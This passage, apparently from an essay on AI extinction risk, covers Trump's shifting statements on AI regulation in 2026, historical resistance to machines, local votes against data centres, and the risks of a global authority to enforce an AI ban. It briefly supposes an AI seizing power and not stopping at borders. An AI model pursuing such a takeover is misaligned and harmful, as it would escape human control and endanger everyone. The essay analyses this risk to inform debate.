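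Trump's statements in autumn 2026 suggest that public pressure can change a leader's tone more easily than policy. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By the end of the month he had signed the voluntary White House accord, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

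Trump had moved from denying the danger of AI to accepting that it needed some management, but he still opposed strict legal limits. Two thirds of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. Vox argues that technology billionaires who became close to his administration have removed obstacles to faster AI development. They may have influenced him, but his concern about China would lead to the same policy, so we can't tell from his statements what their support achieved. Whatever his reasons, a president can veto a bill that most voters support, so companies may need to persuade only him.

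### Whether powerful people would allow it

Most people with money and power would presumably oppose human extinction, since they would die too. If they saw it coming, they could withdraw investment, change the law and send in the police. The hardest part would then be agreeing that extinction was likely and deciding how to respond. AI might help with both, at least if the takeover were gradual.

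This is a good argument against the idea that a few successionists could openly carry out their plan. It is weaker against optimists, who also oppose extinction but don't believe AI will cause it. An investor who sees a 1% risk of extinction and a chance of enormous profits may keep investing even if other people put the risk at 50%.

Even people who say they oppose human extinction may mean different things by it. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include a superintelligent AI. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By such definitions, machines could replace every living person without causing human extinction. These philosophers wouldn't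 necessarily accept that outcome, since billions of people might die. But a company could sincerely promise to protect humanity while counting AI successors as part of it.

Some economic interests also favour keeping humans in charge. Critch proposes strengthening the industries that serve people, because they have a commercial reason to keep their customers alive and well. They also employ far more people than AI companies do. Doctors and accountants already benefit from laws that reserve certain tasks for qualified humans, and they could lobby for more such laws. However, a hospital can serve human patients with almost no human staff, so its owners might join doctors in protecting patients but side with AI companies on replacing doctors.

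### Resistance that failed and resistance that worked

The Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, lost despite widespread local support. Parliament made breaking knitting frames punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Most of the workers couldn't vote, and mill owners could call on the courts and the army.

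The Swing Riots began in 1830, when farm labourers in southern England destroyed threshing machines that took away their winter work. The courts had 19 people hanged and sent almost 500 to Australia. In many places farmers were slow to bring the machines back, so the labourers probably gained some time. But mechanical threshing eventually spread, and farms needed fewer and fewer people.

Both revolts failed partly because the machines were small and scattered, and any farmer or mill owner could buy another. The labourers also had no legal way to ban the machines. Today's opponents of AI can vote, sue and fund campaigns, and a giant data centre is much harder to hide or replace than a threshing machine. But the government of 1812 needed soldiers who would obey it. If AI could do the work of police and soldiers, its owners would depend even less on other people's consent.

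Voters have already used these advantages against data centres. According to Stan, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the 2026 elections. This was a clear victory over a rich industry, but a local one, because a company that can't build in one county may find another, and it can keep training AI in the data centres it already has. But if enough places refused, companies would have fewer new chips running, and AI progress would slow for everyone.

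Opponents of nuclear power in Germany eventually defeated energy companies and politicians who had wanted it for decades. In February 1975, people from the wine-growing villages around Wyhl, in West Germany, occupied the site of a planned reactor. Police removed them, but tens of thousands of protesters came back, and the reactor was never built. The movement helped create the Green party, which later entered the national government, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

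It took 48 years, though, and France, across the Rhine, still got most of its electricity from nuclear power. That hardly mattered to the people of Wyhl, who mainly wanted to avoid a reactor next to their vineyards. A country that banned dangerous AI would gain much less if its neighbour kept building it, because an AI that seized power wouldn't stop at the border.

### The danger of being able to stop everyone

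To stop AI everywhere, opponents would need an authority that could overrule every company and government that wanted to continue. Such an authority could itself be dangerous. If it could search any computer for forbidden AI and shut down any data centre, it could also read the messages of journalists and opposition politicians, or threaten a country's banks and hospitals. Some people who want the state to take over AI development would even let the government stop AI experts from leaving the country.

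The authority might also want powerful AI of its own to catch people who cheat. Some opponents of an early pause think the first group to build AI as good as a human scientist could use it to force everyone else to stop. That group would have the decisive strategic advantage that a ban is supposed to prevent, and everyone else would have to trust it to give up that power.

Suppose global enforcement lowered the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% but created a 5% chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one of these disasters would fall only from 10% to about 9%, so the added risk of dictatorship would cancel most of the benefit. If the chance of a dictatorship were 7%, enforcement would raise the total risk slightly above 10%.

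Some kinds of enforcement need less sweeping powers. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear material in many countries without governing any of them. They can do this because making bomb material takes large, specialised plants, although a few countries have built bombs anyway. As long as dangerous AI needs tens of thousands of chips, inspectors could count chips and check what the biggest data centres are being used for without searching anyone's home. A treaty could forbid the inspectors from developing AI and make their powers expire every few years unless governments renewed them.

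These limits would become harder to enforce as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a dangerous AI needs. Opponents of AI who act early could therefore manage with a much weaker enforcer than those who wait. But an early ban is harder to win, because fewer people are frightened and optimists can still point to the cures and growth it would delay.
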